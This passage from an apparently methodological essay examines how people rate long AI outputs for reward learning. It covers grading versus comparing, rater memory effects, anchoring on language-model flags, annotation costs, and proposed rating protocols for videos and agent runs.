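Every rater in that study gave reasons, so the study can't show whether having to justify a choice changes the choice. People might favour the output whose merits are easier to name. Asking only half the raters for reasons would test this. The extra time hardly matters for long runs, since half a minute adds 1% to a 50-minute comparison. Asking for the number of the deciding step would also be worthwhile, because developers could then see whether those steps cluster near the end.

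### Grading one run or comparing two

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, fitted reward functions to grades of single trajectories. At each training step, their program draws one trajectory from each grade, ranks the trajectories by predicted reward and compares the ranks with the grades:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(\hat R_i - c_i\big)^2$$

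Here $n$ is the number of grades, $c_i$ is the rater's grade (counted from 0), and $\hat R_i$ is the predicted rank. If the grades are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is 2/3. Only the order of the grades matters, so the step from "bad" to "neutral" does not have to equal the step from "neutral" to "good".

Eight people graded 100 clips of one or both of two simulated robots. They chose how many grades to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. On average, they rated their overall workload 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The new grading method trained better robots from these grades than an earlier grading method did. It also matched or beat several methods based on comparing pairs of clips, but only with simulated raters, whose standards never shift. Each method received the same number of labels, so people would have had to watch twice as many clips for the pair-based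 methods.

When real people give grades, the grades are again subject to the context effects known from television research. Kharyal and colleagues partly avoided this by fitting a separate reward function for each person, so one person's harsh 3 was never compared with another's generous 3. A company that pools grades could build each training set from one rater's grades, preferably all given in the same week.

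Grades are also worse than comparisons at separating outputs of similar quality, as Naderi and Cutler found with video calls. But a rater who reads two runs of the same task can grade each one right after reading it and then say which was better, which might add a minute to 50 minutes of reading. The first grade then records an opinion formed while the first run was still fresh. However, the rater may stick to that opinion, as people who judged early did in the garage-sale experiment.

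### Estimating a rater's time weights

To correct for the effect of raters' memory, a developer first has to measure it with pairs that differ only in when a fault occurs. For example, the developer could add the same two seconds of flicker near the beginning of one copy of a generated video and near the end of another. If memory has no effect, raters should choose each copy about half the time. A stronger preference for the copy with the early flicker implies that raters give more weight to the end of the video.

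If a rater prefers the copy with the early fault 65% of the time, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 answers. At two and a half minutes per pair of one-minute videos, that is just under 4 hours per rater, which may be worthwhile for someone who will judge thousands of pairs. At 50 minutes per pair of agent runs, it is 75 hours, so the only practical option is to estimate an average for the whole panel, with each person contributing a few answers.

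As the streaming experiment showed, there is little evidence that people's weights differ. Test pairs may also give misleading weights, because people who see the same scene twice quickly learn where to look. Replay is the safer remedy where it's possible.

### Letting a language model point to the faults

For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed to locate the decisive error in each of 1,243 failed runs of agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. The runs averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word). At 240 words a minute, reading an average run in full would take almost three and a half hours. The agents' own reasoning made up less than a quarter of the text, and most of the rest was what their searches returned.

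A language model therefore read each run first. It was given the question, the agent's wrong answer and the correct answer. It proposed several suspect passages and briefly explained each one. One of four annotators, all from the research team, then confirmed, moved or rejected the proposals and wrote the final label. Each run had only one annotator, and nobody labelled the same runs without proposals, so the effect of the proposals on the labels is unknown.

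Annotators may anchor on the proposals, accepting bad ones and overlooking errors the model didn't flag. In Liang and colleagues' data, 46% of the decisive errors fall in the last third of the run. Search agents may in fact go wrong late, but Liang and colleagues also note that an error is more visible in its later symptoms. A model that flags those symptoms could draw annotators towards the end of the run.

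Anchoring would also make automatic auditors look better than they are, because they would be matching labels that another model had suggested. Liang and colleagues used a different model for the proposals to limit this, but different models can miss the same errors. The best auditor named the exact step in 45% of runs and came close enough in 59%. If the proposals were no better than that, a rater who read only the proposed passage would miss the decisive error in about four runs out of ten. The proposals shown to annotators were probably better, since the model that made them had the right answer and could suggest several places.

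Zouhar and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test of anchoring. Professional translators marked errors either from scratch or starting from an AI's marks, and the researchers made sure that the AI's marks left out some planted nonsense. The translators marked this nonsense 71% of the time with the AI's help and 56% of the time without it, although anchoring should have made them miss it more often with help.

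But with the AI's help, translators scored the damaged version below the original less often, in 76% of cases instead of 86%. The average score for the originals fell from 79.5 to 75.8, while the average for the damaged versions stayed at 52.6. The AI's many marks may have made good translations look worse, which narrowed the gap in scores between good and bad ones.

Two raters agreed more with AI help (a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.38), but people who start from the same marks will agree more whether or not the marks are right. When the AI marked nothing, translators added nothing in 88% of cases. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI missed little, but anchoring could produce the same result. Nonsense about squirrels in an 18-word sentence is hard to overlook, so the test is weak evidence of whether raters would catch a subtle error among 73 messages.

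Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants caught 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but 31% of the errors they could see only by applying a rule. A bonus for accuracy made no difference, and people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Participants who had to type in the correct value when they rejected a suggested figure rejected fewer suggestions, both false and true, so rejecting a suggestion should take no more effort than accepting it. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so its results don't show how much the suggestions themselves misled people.

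AI help can still let reviewers find faults they would miss alone. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), reviewers had an hour to find errors planted in a research paper written by an AI agent. Four reviewers who could question a second AI about the agent's records found 3.5 errors each on average, while four who had only the paper and the code found 0.25. The groups were tiny, and the assisted one also had more records, but the difference is very large.

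Omissions are harder for a model to flag because there is no passage to point to. *DiscoveryAgent* describes a report from which a warning about reused test data had been removed, and all three AI audits missed the removal. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI judges of clinical notes. It also cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, though they did no better on plain errors.

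A blind spot matters more for reward learning than average accuracy does. Suppose unaided raters catch 60% of faults of every kind. A model flags 60% of all faults, raters confirm 90% of those, and they catch only 30% of the unflagged ones. The share caught rises to

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 66\%$$

If the model never flags omissions, however, raters catch half as many of them as before. The reward function trained on their judgments will then penalize omissions less, and the agent will leave more out.

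Showing the flags only after the rater has read the run and recorded a verdict would protect that verdict from anchoring, but it would save no time. Withholding a random tenth of the flags would take less of the raters' time. If raters find the faults whose flags were withheld less often than people working without any flags, the flags are narrowing their attention.

### What 1,000 agent runs cost

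The estimates below assume 100-step runs that take 25 minutes to read. In the segment design, a rater reads three 10-step segments of each run and has two and a half minutes for the task description, for a total of 10 minutes. In the design with flags, a rater has 13 minutes to check the flagged passages, and people read another 100 runs in full without flags as a control.

| Design | Hours | Half-hour sessions |
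|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs, each graded once | 417 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 pairs, one rater each | 833 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 pairs, three raters each | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 runs, three segments each | 167 | 334 |
| 1,000 runs with model flags, plus the control | 258 | 600 |

If 20 raters each did four sessions a day, the 6,000 sessions would take 15 weeks, long enough for their standards to drift. With one run per session, raters would also have a break between the two runs in every comparison. Under the 90-minute limit that Schatz and colleagues suggested, both runs fit into one session.

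A rater who spends 25 minutes on a run as long as those in *SearchAuditor* can read only about an eighth of the text. Reading 1,000 such runs in full would take about 3,400 hours.

Judging segments saves 250 hours because nobody reads the other 70 steps. If the three segments are chosen at random from ten, a fault that is visible in a single step has a 30% chance of being seen. In Hu and colleagues' runs, the median delay between an error and its first visible effect was 17 steps. At that distance, no 10-step segment can contain both, and the chance that both fall in sampled segments is 7%. Even then, the same person has to judge both segments to connect them.

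A single 30-step segment takes as long to read and has about an 18% chance of containing both ends of a 17-step gap, unless the gap lies near the beginning or end of the run. It can never contain both ends of a 40-step gap. Segments are therefore suited to finding local faults, such as a badly written command, but are a poor way to find broken plans.

Checking the raters takes additional expert time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *How Humans Help LLMs* how many of a rater's judgments an expert must check to tell a careful rater from one who sometimes guesses. For three of four datasets of preferences between chatbot answers, the number was roughly 100 to 500 per rater, even under favourable assumptions. At 50 minutes per pair, checking that many would take an expert 83 to 417 hours per rater.

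Liu and colleagues recommend repeating items instead. If a rater answers carefully with probability $\eta$, and $\delta$ measures how often careful people waver, the chance of the same answer both times is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,(1-\delta)$$

This catches guessing but not a stable bias. A rater who ignores the first half of every run can be perfectly consistent.

### A protocol for a 60-second video and one for a long agent run

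In the two tables, "tested" means that someone has measured either how well the step works or the problem it addresses. It doesn't mean that anyone has tried the whole protocol.

| Step for a pair of 60-second videos | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Give every rater a new random order. | Tested only on television viewers, whose ratings shifted with the order of clips |
| 2. Have one group judge picture quality on 5-second excerpts. | Tested only on television viewers, who judged compression about as well at 5 seconds as at 10 |
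| 3. Have another group watch each video in full and press a key at each fault. | Untested. Sliders removed the recency effect in half-minute television clips |
| 4. After each video, ask for a pass or fail on a few points, such as whether faces and clothes stay the same. | Tested on generated video, where raters agreed more on this than on comparisons, but not shown for a full minute |
| 5. Allow replay, then ask which video is better and which moment decided it. | Untested |
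| 6. Mix in pairs with the same fault in the first or last 10 seconds. | Tested only on television viewers, in sequences of up to 30 seconds |
| 7. End the session after half an hour. | Tested only on television viewers and similar panels, who stayed reliable for 90 minutes |

Watching both videos twice and answering the questions takes about five and a half minutes, so a rater can judge five pairs per session. With three raters per pair, 1,000 pairs take about 275 hours of rater time, not counting the excerpts.

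| Step for a long agent run | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Give the rater the task, a checklist and the full command output, but hide the agent's final report. | Untested |
| 2. Have the rater read from the first step and note suspect steps by number. | Untested |
| 3. Reveal the report and ask whether the run succeeded and whether it did any harm. | Tested on agent runs for success, where pairs of students agreed 88% of the time. Untested for harm |
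| 4. If it failed, have two raters separately name the step that caused the failure. Call in a third if they are more than five steps apart. | Tested on agent runs, where two students named the same step only 40% of the time |
| 5. Show the model's flags, with a random tenth withheld, and store the verdicts from before and after. | Untested. The nearest test used short translations |
| 6. Ask for a grade, and for a preference if the rater has read two runs of the same task. | Untested. People have graded clips of simulated robots |
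| 7. Mix in pairs of records that reach the same final state, with a detour early in one and late in the other. | Untested |
| 8. Take a break after each run. | Tested only on television viewers and similar panels, with much shorter items |

If two raters each spend 25 minutes reading a run and 5 minutes on the flags and questions, 1,000 runs take 1,000 hours. If half of the runs fail, and raters disagree about the cause as often as Zhang and colleagues' students did, about 250 runs need a third reading, which adds 104 hours. The total is less than half the time three raters per pair would take, but it covers 1,000 runs instead of 2,000.
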